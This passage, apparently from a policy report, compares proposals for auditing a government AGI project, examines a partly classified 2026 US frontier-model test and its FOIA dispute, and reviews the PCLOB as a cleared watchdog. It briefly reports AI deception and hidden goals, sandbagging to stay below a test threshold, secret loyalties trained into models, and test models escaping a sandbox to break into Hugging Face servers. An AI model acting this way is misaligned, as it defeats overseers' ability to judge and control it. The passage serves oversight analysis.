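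Harris and Harris urge the government to commit to as much transparency and oversight as it can, partly because allies would trust an accountable American project more than a Chinese one. They do not list what the government should publish.

### An inspector general and a board with a veto

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) discusses how to make a centralized government AGI project less dangerous, and it gives the fullest account of who would check such a project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development.

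A civilian board of technical experts would sit at the top, with legal authority from Congress and the same access to data centers, information and staff as contractors on site. Technical teams would have to bring the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. They would need approval from a supermajority of the board before training a model, before refining it with further training, before using it inside the project and before connecting it to more systems.

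The closest precedent for choosing the members is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The AGI board could stop the work, whereas the nuclear board can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy may reject.

An internal audit team would check that staff followed the safety rules and would look for ways the project's safety methods could fail. Some of this work could go to the Defense Department's inspector general, who investigates the department from within, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either has the technical skill. The paper therefore suggests a special inspector general, like those who monitored the reconstruction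 of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank bailout.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint but would not decide how much risk to accept. A 1983 National Research Council report, mostly about hazardous chemicals, urged agencies to distinguish between measuring a risk and deciding what to do about it. It did not recommend giving the two jobs to different people, because they might communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate them anyway, because competition with a foreign rival could distort the estimates. The paper admits that nobody has a well-established way to make such estimates.

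Engineers who disagreed with a decision could use a channel modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of three people, ideally from outside the engineer's chain of command, would hear the case, and a surrogate could present it to keep the engineer anonymous. Existing whistleblower law offers weaker protection because it covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, which may be hard to prove when experts disagree about AI risks. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests also covering anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

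The board would do well on access, competence and power. It is also the only new body in the plan that might count as external review, because the audit and risk teams would be part of the project.

The public would learn much less. The law already requires the defense secretary to send Congress the inspector general's findings twice a year and make them public within 60 days, except for anything that could threaten national security. The paper presents this as a useful process for an AGI project too. It gives more specific advice about China, recommending that if the project stopped training because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the United States should tell China about the pause and ideally provide verifiable evidence of the dangerous capability. The paper makes no similar recommendation for informing Americans.

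### One project or several countries

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organization Forethought calls it very unclear whether the government should merge the labs but leans against it, mainly because a merger would concentrate power.

Competing labs act as unofficial auditors because they have the skill to recognize malpractice and a commercial reason to expose it. If the labs merged into a single project, fewer people would have that skill or incentive, and someone could more easily train a secret loyalty into the model without anyone noticing. The project could promise to be open about its capabilities and risk analyses, but its leaders could reverse that policy. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had become enormously powerful.

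This directly challenges Aschenbrenner's fifth premise. The American constitutional order has long controlled a very powerful army, but that army consists of people who can refuse orders. Harris and Harris also doubt that the existing checks would hold, although they are much more sympathetic to a national project.

Forethought's later research note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), tries to solve the problem by adding governments. It tentatively favors a coalition of democracies modeled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organization that ran communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds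 of the founders. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers.

These measures protect governments from one another, especially the other eight from the United States, but do little for outsiders. The draft treaty requires oversight of members who train very large models outside the project, but it provides no auditor for the project itself. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Deploying a model and several other decisions that the treaty lists as major would need a two-thirds vote. Publishing a safety finding is not on that list, so the United States could apparently block it alone.

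### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness about AGI would intensify the race to build it. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he explained why he had changed his mind.

Kokotajlo guesses that the public typically hears about a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects the leaders of any AGI project to lengthen that gap because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. He also expects secrecy to become easier as AI systems do more of the research and fewer people need to know about it. Only a few research teams, the leadership and the security staff would then know about the newest system. A few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether it was trustworthy, and a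 similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to dismiss.

According to Kokotajlo, bringing in the president would not solve this and might make it worse. If a company has told the president about its work and asked for help keeping it from China, the president may see an employee who later blows the whistle as a traitor. The president cannot judge the safety case personally, and every outside expert who could help is another possible leak.

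Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that its overseers believe to be aligned. Some faults are easy to notice and fix, but a system with the wrong goals may try to hide them, and its overseers may already have trusted it with a great deal. Even if the system does what it is told, those few overseers will control it. They might use it to take over the government, or ask it how to avoid being tried for reckless decisions they made along the way.

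His compromise keeps the weights secret but opens to outsiders almost everything else needed to judge the project. The public would know what the latest systems could do and could watch and criticize the people making the big decisions. Scientists would do alignment research on the newest models. A developer whose system reached certain test scores would post its best internal results on a public leaderboard. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use. The developer would publish and update a safety case, and employees could criticize it online without getting their posts approved.

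Kokotajlo wrote these rules mainly for companies, which could adopt them voluntarily or under government orders. A government AGI project could adopt most of them too. Employees' freedom to criticize would be the hardest to preserve, because staff often could not explain a safety concern without revealing classified information.

### Plan A: publish nearly all the research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 proposal by Kokotajlo and five co-authors, is much more radical. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, delay superintelligence until 2040 and make AI research public. Companies would still own the research data centers. Each country could send auditors to the other's licensed sites to check that monitoring equipment was working, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains.

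A supplement called *Transparency Plan* explains how to publish the research without releasing the models. Code, prompts and the models' written reasoning would go into a database that anyone could request material from. Weights and some training data would go into a second database that no human could read directly. To protect the weights, the project would limit total outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, and anyone could inspect a log of what had been sent out. The public could also buy computing time at the site and run experiments on unfinished models.

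The supplement compares this with two more closed arrangements. In "filtered transparency," researchers and auditors work inside a guarded boundary, and the auditors' reports are redacted before release. In "algorithmic security," the researchers and auditors may not leave or communicate with anyone outside. The supplement concedes that people outside could not then exercise meaningful oversight and would have to trust the auditors. A state AGI project with the strictest security would look much like algorithmic security.

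According to *Transparency Plan*, another advantage of the public version is that anyone can write a risk analysis, and a cheater can't predict who will examine the logs or how. The paper argues that governments that rely on a few experts with access will mostly end up consulting employees of the companies they are trying to regulate. Rival companies make better auditors because they want to catch each other, but they share an interest in avoiding rules for the whole industry.

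All this depends on a deal with China. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* points out that if the United States raced alone, its leaders could more easily claim to need exclusive access to the models and argue that transparency would slow the country down.

### Would disclosure speed up rivals?

The main objection to Kokotajlo's compromise is that it would help competitors. He replies that competitors are already racing about as hard as they can. He says China's government will find out what is happening whether or not Americans do, and points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He also argues that a published safety case would not help China's government build anything faster.

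Readers who replied to the essay pointed out that this argument hardly applies to other American companies or developers of open models, who don't have Soviet-quality spies. Test results would show them which research direction had worked and help them raise money to follow it. With access to the model, they could also train their own models on its answers. Another reader replied that the industry and its investors already mostly know what is going on through rumors. Officials and the public can dismiss those rumors as hype, so they would learn more from a credible disclosure.

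A state project that had absorbed its domestic competitors could worry less about them. The threat from foreign rivals depends largely on whether China could push much harder than it already does, which Harris and Harris say is unclear. Forethought expects that merging the Western labs would make China speed up and try harder to steal the weights. If Forethought is right, announcing a breakthrough could have a similar effect.

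The wartime comparison also supports Kokotajlo less than he suggests. Secrecy failed against the Soviet Union but worked against Germany and Japan. Disclosure would most help countries with weaker intelligence services.

Another disagreement is about how long anyone can keep research methods secret. *Transparency Plan*, whose authors say they are not security experts, makes very rough guesses that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under near-total openness, 47 percent under filtered transparency, and 14 percent if nobody could leave the site. If these guesses are right, a project whose researchers can leave the site would give up most outside review to protect another fifth of its methods. But the guesses don't cover how quickly the methods would leak, and even a year's delay could be valuable when progress is this fast. Critics of Plan A also worry that people could use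 newly published methods to make existing open models dangerous.

The value of outside reviewers is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo's claim that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety case is a guess. The evidence about the effects of limited access is better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent months on a report about the risk of losing control of AI at several companies. A staff member described the process in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*.

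METR had to justify each piece of information it wanted to publish, so it could not ask broad questions such as how a company trained its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the material. When colleagues elsewhere saw it, they raised many new considerations. In a related exercise, one employee worked inside a company for three weeks and could not tell his manager how it was going.

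This is one evaluator's account, and evaluators naturally want more access. But the new considerations came up only after more people could read the evidence, which is a problem for any plan that relies on a few cleared auditors. The evaluator accepts that total openness would erase much of the United States' lead over China and expects that governments will probably have to settle for third-party audits.

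### The plans compared

| Plan | Who audits | Who may see secret material | What the public learns, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | No auditor named; Congress has some role | Vetted researchers | Not stated |
| Harris and Harris | An oversight team that talks directly to researchers | Staff with clearances or equivalent private checks | As much as possible; no list or date |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | A board, an internal audit team, perhaps a special inspector general, and the GAO | Board members, with the same access as on-site contractors | Redacted inspector general findings, within 60 days of reaching Congress |
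| Forethought, single Western project | Outside oversight, by no named body | Not stated | Capabilities and risk analyses; no date |
| Forethought, international project | No auditor named; partner governments share control | Founding governments each hold part of the encrypted weights | Not stated |
| Kokotajlo | At least 10,000 outside researchers, and the public | Developer's staff; outsiders use the models but do not get the weights | Capabilities and a safety case, once a system reaches set test scores |
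| AI Futures Project, Plan A | American and Chinese auditors, and anyone else | No human reads the weights directly | Almost all research, nearly at once |

Some of the gaps would matter in practice. Kokotajlo does not name anyone to check that a developer's leaderboard includes its best model, so the public would have to rely on employees to report a missing model. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety and mostly leaves aside the danger that the project's leaders will abuse their power. The board could stop a model that might escape human control, but would have no clear authority over a safe one that officials wanted to use against their political opponents. None of the plans that would keep research secret sets a date for declassifying it.

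## The classified United States test for frontier AI models, 2026

In the summer of 2026, the United States set up a partly classified government test of frontier AI models. Private companies build and own the models, and officials examine some of them before release. Government AGI projects are still only plans, and this test is the closest current case because officials have had to decide what to hide about testing very capable models, and outsiders have tried to obtain the rules under the same secrecy laws that would cover a government project. However, a company can complain in public or decline to take part, and a government laboratory would have much less freedom to do either.

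### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that gave several agencies 60 days to create a benchmark and a framework.

The benchmark is a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. A model that reaches a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director and other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

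The framework is voluntary for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", which the company helps officials choose. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The same section says it should not be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A White House statement quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order* also said, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models."

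The benchmark is also narrow. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order leaves out privacy, civil liberties and public safety. A model that deceived its overseers could stay below the threshold if it were only mediocre at hacking.

### Why critics call it licensing

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, nevertheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Critics who take this view mostly cite events in the weeks after the order.

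On June 12 the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a directive that led it to suspend worldwide access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. The department relied on an export-control power that the government had never used to control access to an AI model, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). At first, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to trusted partners that government agencies had designated. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Also in June, OpenAI agreed in informal talks to limit its forthcoming models to government-vetted partners, according to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026).

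A company that has watched a competitor lose its best models in ninety minutes has a strong reason to volunteer. But officials had not finished the framework when either episode happened, so neither shows that a company would suffer for declining to join it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that if major developers decline, the government will not see their models at all.

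If the critics are right, companies have fewer protections than under an ordinary licensing law, which would normally set out criteria and a way to appeal. Executive Order 14409 creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thought the NSA's director had misjudged its model could not sue under the order.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. It would not describe the framework or name the companies that had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Policymakers had expected to see details, because the order classified the benchmark but did not label the framework classified. An official acknowledged that some things were unclassified but told Axios "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

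Three of the largest developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had commented on a draft of the framework. A source told Fortune for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that only a handful of companies attended officials' discussions of it, and those companies agreed to the arrangement. The framework reportedly covers state-of-the-art closed-source models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that pose national security risks. Smaller and open-source labs worried that customers would prefer models that seemed to have government approval.

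In September more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. The consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute were among the groups that signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

### The lawsuit and the Vaughn index

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns and litigates against authoritarian government, had already sent FOIA requests on August 7 to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department bureau that had issued the Anthropic directive. It asked for the framework's text, the participating companies and the legal authority for the program. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the government had set up under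 the same order. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the thresholds.

Protect Democracy sued on September 1, asking the court to order the agencies to finish searching for the records by September 15 and hand them over by September 30. It argued that every new model went through rules the public could not see, so an answer at the usual pace would come too late to be useful. Instead, the two sides filed a joint report on September 15 that narrowed the request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms GOLD EAGLE offered to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs.

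On October 30 the cyber director's office replied for all four agencies. They had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. Agreeing to narrow a request does not normally stop an agency from claiming exemptions for the records that remain, although The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* presents the response as a refusal despite the September agreement.

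The reply came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. The name comes from *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), in which a federal appeals court recognized that a requester cannot easily argue about a document that only the government has read. The index gives the requester something specific to dispute and saves the judge from searching the files alone. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes this one:

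| Withheld records | Pages | Dates | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security; another secrecy law; internal advice and privileged communications |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authorities | 7 | May 24 | Internal advice and privileged communications |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security; another secrecy law; confidential business information |

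Outsiders could learn from this short list that the framework for reviewing the country's most capable models is seven pages long. They could also learn that officials were approving trusted partners by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework. The government said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. Companies therefore seem to propose their own customers, which would leave an organization that is not already a customer with no obvious way to become a partner.

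The government cited only a draft executive order, written nine days before Trump signed the final one, as the program's legal authority. That suggests the agencies found no separate legal opinion or statute to cite, although a narrow search could have produced the same result. The index also lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE. The government may never have written them down, or the search may have missed them.

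The national security claim, which applies only to properly classified information, is hard to reconcile with what the official told Axios in August. Perhaps the official was wrong, part of the document is classified, or someone classified it later. Executive Order 13526, the general order on classification, allows an agency to classify a document after receiving a request for it, but only under the direction of the agency's head, deputy or designated senior official. According to *Bot Mutiny*, the government warned of "grave damage to national security", which does not exactly match the wording for any of the three standard classification levels.

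The claim of privilege for internal advice also has a weakness. That privilege protects deliberation before a decision, and the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) that it does not cover final opinions explaining what an agency has decided. An adopted framework looks more like a final rule than advice. However, the government also invoked the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents.

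Bot Mutiny found no ruling on any of these claims as of November 6, and none was known by early December. If Protect Democracy contests the withholding, the judge could read all 60 pages privately in an afternoon. The Supreme Court did not read the withheld material in *Reynolds*.

### What needs to stay secret

The government has given little public explanation beyond these legal grounds, but some of the secrecy is easy to defend. Hickok, who is critical of the order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. The test questions also need to be kept from developers, even honest ones. If the questions got into a model's training data, the model could score well by remembering the answers. A developer who knew the questions could also train a model to do badly on them and so keep it below the threshold.

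Whether to keep the threshold itself secret is harder to decide. If the government published it, a developer would know exactly how weak a model had to appear to avoid review. But the order allows the government to share assessments with the developers who have the most reason to cheat, so it may tell them the threshold anyway. Keeping it from everyone else does little to stop them from cheating.

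Publishing a list of trusted partners would help thieves, because each partner has early access to a powerful model and some may have weak security. It could also reveal companies' customers to their competitors. Neither reason for secrecy applies to the criteria for becoming a partner. A hospital or a small power company could use published criteria to apply, and Congress could use them to check for favoritism.

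Most of the remaining rules look ordinary. The order requires the framework to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, and how the government may use the models. A passage on where the government stores the models might help a thief, but the agencies could black that out. It is much harder to see how an attacker would use the name of the statute behind the program, the length of the review, or the procedure for disputing a decision. FOIA normally requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, but the agencies told Protect Democracy that they could not separate anything in 60 pages.

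The secrecy also makes it harder for other researchers to help. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Protect Democracy points out that outside evaluators studying this failure could not tell whether the government's review tests for it. Publishing the general categories of tests would let them know without revealing the questions.

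### The Commerce Department's testing center

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body, already tested frontier models and published some of the results. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It has a staff of roughly 30, according to CNN, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI.

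In May 2026 the center signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A few days later the center deleted the announcement from its website at the White House's request, sources told CNN. In June, officials told it to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes. Testing continued, but outsiders lost their main official source of results.

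The center's independence then came into question. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November, reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and money, both of which would help it. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has had no permanent head since its last director resigned, and the director before that lasted only days.

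An informal arrangement is harder to oversee than a formal transfer, because Congress has no order or budget line to examine. If someone at the White House asked the center to soften a finding, there might be no record of it.

Authority has since become more concentrated. In late November Jay Clayton, already director of national intelligence and Trump's AI czar, also became acting national cyber director, according to *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026). Clayton also leads the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. He now both oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and runs the office that refused Protect Democracy's request. A senior official told Sabin that Clayton intends to hold the cyber post only until the Senate confirms a successor.

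### Outside assessors with clearances

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points to a weakness in the NSA's role. The agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the agency has the position or expertise to catch a mistake. The proposal, by Mingyan Liu, would keep the benchmark classified and bring in auditors with security clearances from federally funded research and development centers. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term technical work for the government under contract.

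Liu's candidates already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses the testing center, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the work each partner does.

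This would be a clear improvement for tests of private models, but it would work much less well for a state AGI project. The research centers are independent of AI companies because the government pays them. If the government were also the developer, the centers would be auditing their own sponsor. Liu suggests that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, should choose the assessors. For an AGI project, the assessors would need a sponsor outside the agencies building the model, perhaps Congress, and a rule preventing the project from canceling their contract after a bad report.

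### How the scheme does on the four tests

The government's access is limited and depends on the company's consent. The 30 days end with the model's planned release to trusted partners, so the access provision may never apply to a model that a company keeps for its own use. That gap would be serious for a state AGI project, which might never release its model to anyone.

*Competence* is the scheme's best feature. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the Commerce center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But some officials wanted to send the tests through the NSA, while others told CNN that only the center had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the job. Outsiders cannot judge the quality of the tests.

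The testers do not depend on the companies for money, so in that respect they are more independent than the Illinois auditor. They are much less independent of the executive branch, which is also a customer. The Congressional Research Service notes that a presidential memorandum of June 5 directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An official who wants to use a model soon may be reluctant to delay it. In a state project, the same official might also be responsible for building the model.

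The scheme's power is harder to judge. Nobody at the companies or in the government has a legal duty to act on the Commerce center's findings, and the order disclaims any licensing power. Yet the Commerce Department got two models taken offline in ninety minutes, so the government can act forcefully against a company when it wants to. If the model belonged to the government, the officials deciding whether to stop it would work for the same president as the people who built it.

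Nobody outside the executive branch has a guaranteed way to check the tests themselves. Hickok notes that the order gives no role to the GAO, Congress's auditor, and does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. The remaining outside check was Protect Democracy's lawsuit, which was fully independent of the government. It produced a list of titles, dates and page counts twelve weeks after the first request.

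## The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board: an independent watchdog with clearances

Protect Democracy's lawsuit produced only a list of titles because the government would not let the group read the documents. Another approach is to give a few independent people clearances, let them read everything, and have them tell the public as much as they can. The United States has tried this with the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a small agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. In 2014 the board publicly reported that a secret surveillance program was illegal and that it could not find an attack the program had stopped. Since early 2025 the board has had one member.

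### What the law lets the board do

Congress created the board in 2004, on the advice of the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks, and placed it inside the Executive Office of the President. Hatch (2012), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, notes that critics saw it as a presidential appendage. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Hendrix (2025), in an interview for *Watching the Watchers*, that the White House made 200 changes to the board's first report and that a member resigned. In 2007 Congress rebuilt the board as an independent agency, though still within the executive branch.

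PCLOB's current statute, *42 USC 2000ee*, provides for a full-time chair and four part-time members. The president appoints all five to six-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to the same party, and none may hold another federal job. Three members make a quorum.

The board may see any relevant record in the executive branch, including classified ones, and interview any federal employee there. Unlike most people with clearances, it decides for itself what it needs to know. If an agency refuses, the board complains to the agency's head, who must then provide the material. The statute has no provision for what happens if the head also refuses.

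The board has less power over people outside the government. It must ask the attorney general to subpoena documents from a phone company, for example. The attorney general has 30 days to issue the subpoena or explain in writing why not, and must report any refusal to the judiciary committees in Congress. The attorney general, a member of the president's cabinet, can therefore keep the board from compelling a contractor to cooperate.

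The board's remit is also limited to efforts to protect the country from terrorism, so it would not cover most of a state AGI project. A clause that Congress added in 2015, listed in Counsel Stack's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, denies the board any right to information about covert action, meaning operations abroad that the government does not intend to acknowledge. The secret attacks on rival AI projects that Harris and Harris recommend would probably count as covert action.

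The board can only advise. It must report to Congress and the president at least twice a year, in unclassified form as far as possible. The reports must include any dissenting views and list the proposals that officials carried out against the board's advice. The law also requires the board to publish its reports as fully as the protection of classified information allows, but it cannot declassify anything itself.

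### The report on telephone records

In June 2013 a leak revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A group of senators and President Obama asked the board to investigate. Its first full-time chair, David Medine, had started work only days earlier.

Secret court orders required phone companies to give the NSA new call records every day. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years. An analyst who had reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism could look up everyone that number had been in contact with, then those people's contacts, then the contacts of those contacts. The board calculated that if every number had 75 new contacts, a single search would bring in the records of more than 420,000 numbers (75 × 75 × 75).

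Board members received classified briefings, watched a demonstration of the system, studied the court's orders and held public meetings. In January 2014 they published the *Report on the Telephone Records Program*.

The government had relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Three of the five members concluded that it did not authorize the program, for four reasons:

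1. The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
2. Nearly everyone's calls could be "relevant" to an investigation only if the word had no limits.
3. The statute covered records that companies already had, and did not let the government demand new ones every day.
4. The statute allowed the FBI to obtain records for its own investigations, but the NSA was the agency receiving them.

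The majority also found that the program violated a separate law on when phone companies may give customer records to the government. The majority raised constitutional concerns but based its legal conclusion on the statutes. The surveillance court first approved the program in 2006, but none of its judges wrote an opinion explaining the legal basis until August 2013, after the leak.

Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented. They thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable and wanted to keep the program with more safeguards. All five members supported some immediate limits, such as stopping searches at the second step and deleting records after three years.

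The board then examined whether the program worked. Officials had publicly credited NSA surveillance with contributing to 54 counterterrorism successes, and 12 of those involved the phone records. The board found no case of a threat to the United States in which the program "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". In one case, the program had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego man who had sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

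In other cases, the records mostly gave investigators more information about people they already knew about, or reassured them that a foreign plot had no American connection. Cook thought the majority undervalued that reassurance, which can free investigators to look elsewhere. Only people with clearances could have had this argument, because the evidence for the program's value was in classified files.

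After the leak, the government declassified many of the court's orders before the report came out, which let the board set out its legal reasoning in public. Intelligence agencies reviewed the report's factual sections before publication to check their accuracy and look for classified information.

Obama heard the board's conclusions before announcing on January 17, 2014 that searches would stop at the second step and would normally need a judge's approval. He did not accept that the program was illegal. In May 2015, a federal appeals court agreed with the board's majority that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The NSA continued bulk collection, with a short interruption, until a new law ended it that November. It is hard to tell how much the board influenced these changes, because a separate presidential panel had also urged Obama to stop storing the records and the leak had made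 the program a political problem.

The board took about seven months to report, and the NSA kept collecting data for another 22 months. If AI methods improved as fast as they did from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed for a given level of performance would fall to about a seventh in 22 months. A board for an AGI project would have to report much faster, and somebody would have to be able to act on its report.

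### The same members defend another program

In July 2014 the same five members reported on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. This law lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad, with help from American companies and without individual warrants. The collection also picks up messages from Americans who communicate with those foreigners.

The board found the core of the program lawful and valuable. In about 30 of the cases it reviewed, information from Section 702 had first alerted investigators to terrorists or plots. But it warned that some features pushed the program "close to the line of constitutional reasonableness". It was particularly concerned about the unknown volume of Americans' messages collected and about officials searching the collection for named Americans.

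The government declassified more than 100 facts for this report, which made it one of the best public explanations of how the program operated. Some civil liberties groups, including EFF, rejected its legal conclusions.

The two reports made the board more credible. Critics could not easily dismiss members who had called one program illegal as defenders of the NSA when they approved another. An AGI project would benefit from a watchdog with that reputation, because few people who could not see the evidence would believe the project's own assurance that its model was safe.

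### Years without a quorum

After Congress made the board independent, it took almost five years to get a quorum, Nojeim told Hendrix. The NSA was collecting phone records throughout that time. The board later shrank to one member, a Republican, in 2017 and 2018, and to two members, both Democrats, in 2021 and 2022.

The board needs three members to open a new investigation or issue a report as a board. Travis LeBlanc, a Democratic member until 2025, said that when the board last lost its quorum, its most advanced project was an inquiry into facial recognition at airports. The inquiry had been going on for several years, but the one remaining member could not issue a board report on it.

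Congress has made some changes to help the board function despite vacancies. A 2018 amendment lets the remaining members hire staff when there is no chair, if they all agree. Since 2022, members whose terms have expired may stay for up to a year while they wait for a successor or reappointment. Neither change helps much if the president removes members before their terms end, and Congress left the quorum at three.

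### The firings and *Trump v. Slaughter*

On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump took office again, a White House official emailed LeBlanc and Edward Felten, another Democratic member, telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts. They refused, and Trump fired them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. He also removed the third Democrat, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. That same month, Trump dismissed inspectors general across the government.

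Nojeim and Lorenzo Perez (2025), in *Trump's Sacking of PCLOB Members Threatens Data Privacy*, warned that the firings also endangered an agreement on sending personal data from Europe to the United States. The European Commission's decision approving the agreement mentioned the board 31 times and stressed the board's independence. Allies who shared an AGI project might rely on an American watchdog in the same way, and a president could remove that assurance within a week.

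LeBlanc and Felten sued. The first legal question was whether Congress had protected them from being fired, because the statute calls the agency independent but does not limit removals. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that Congress had protected them by implication. Otherwise, he wrote, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

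An appeals court put that ruling on hold in July. In the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three judges said that Congress must use very clear language to restrict the president's power to remove officials. Courts had occasionally inferred a restriction, but only for bodies that decide cases, and this board analyzes programs and gives advice. The judges were deciding only what should happen during the appeal, so their view of the law was preliminary. Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported that in October the court postponed the appeal until the Supreme Court had ruled on a similar case.

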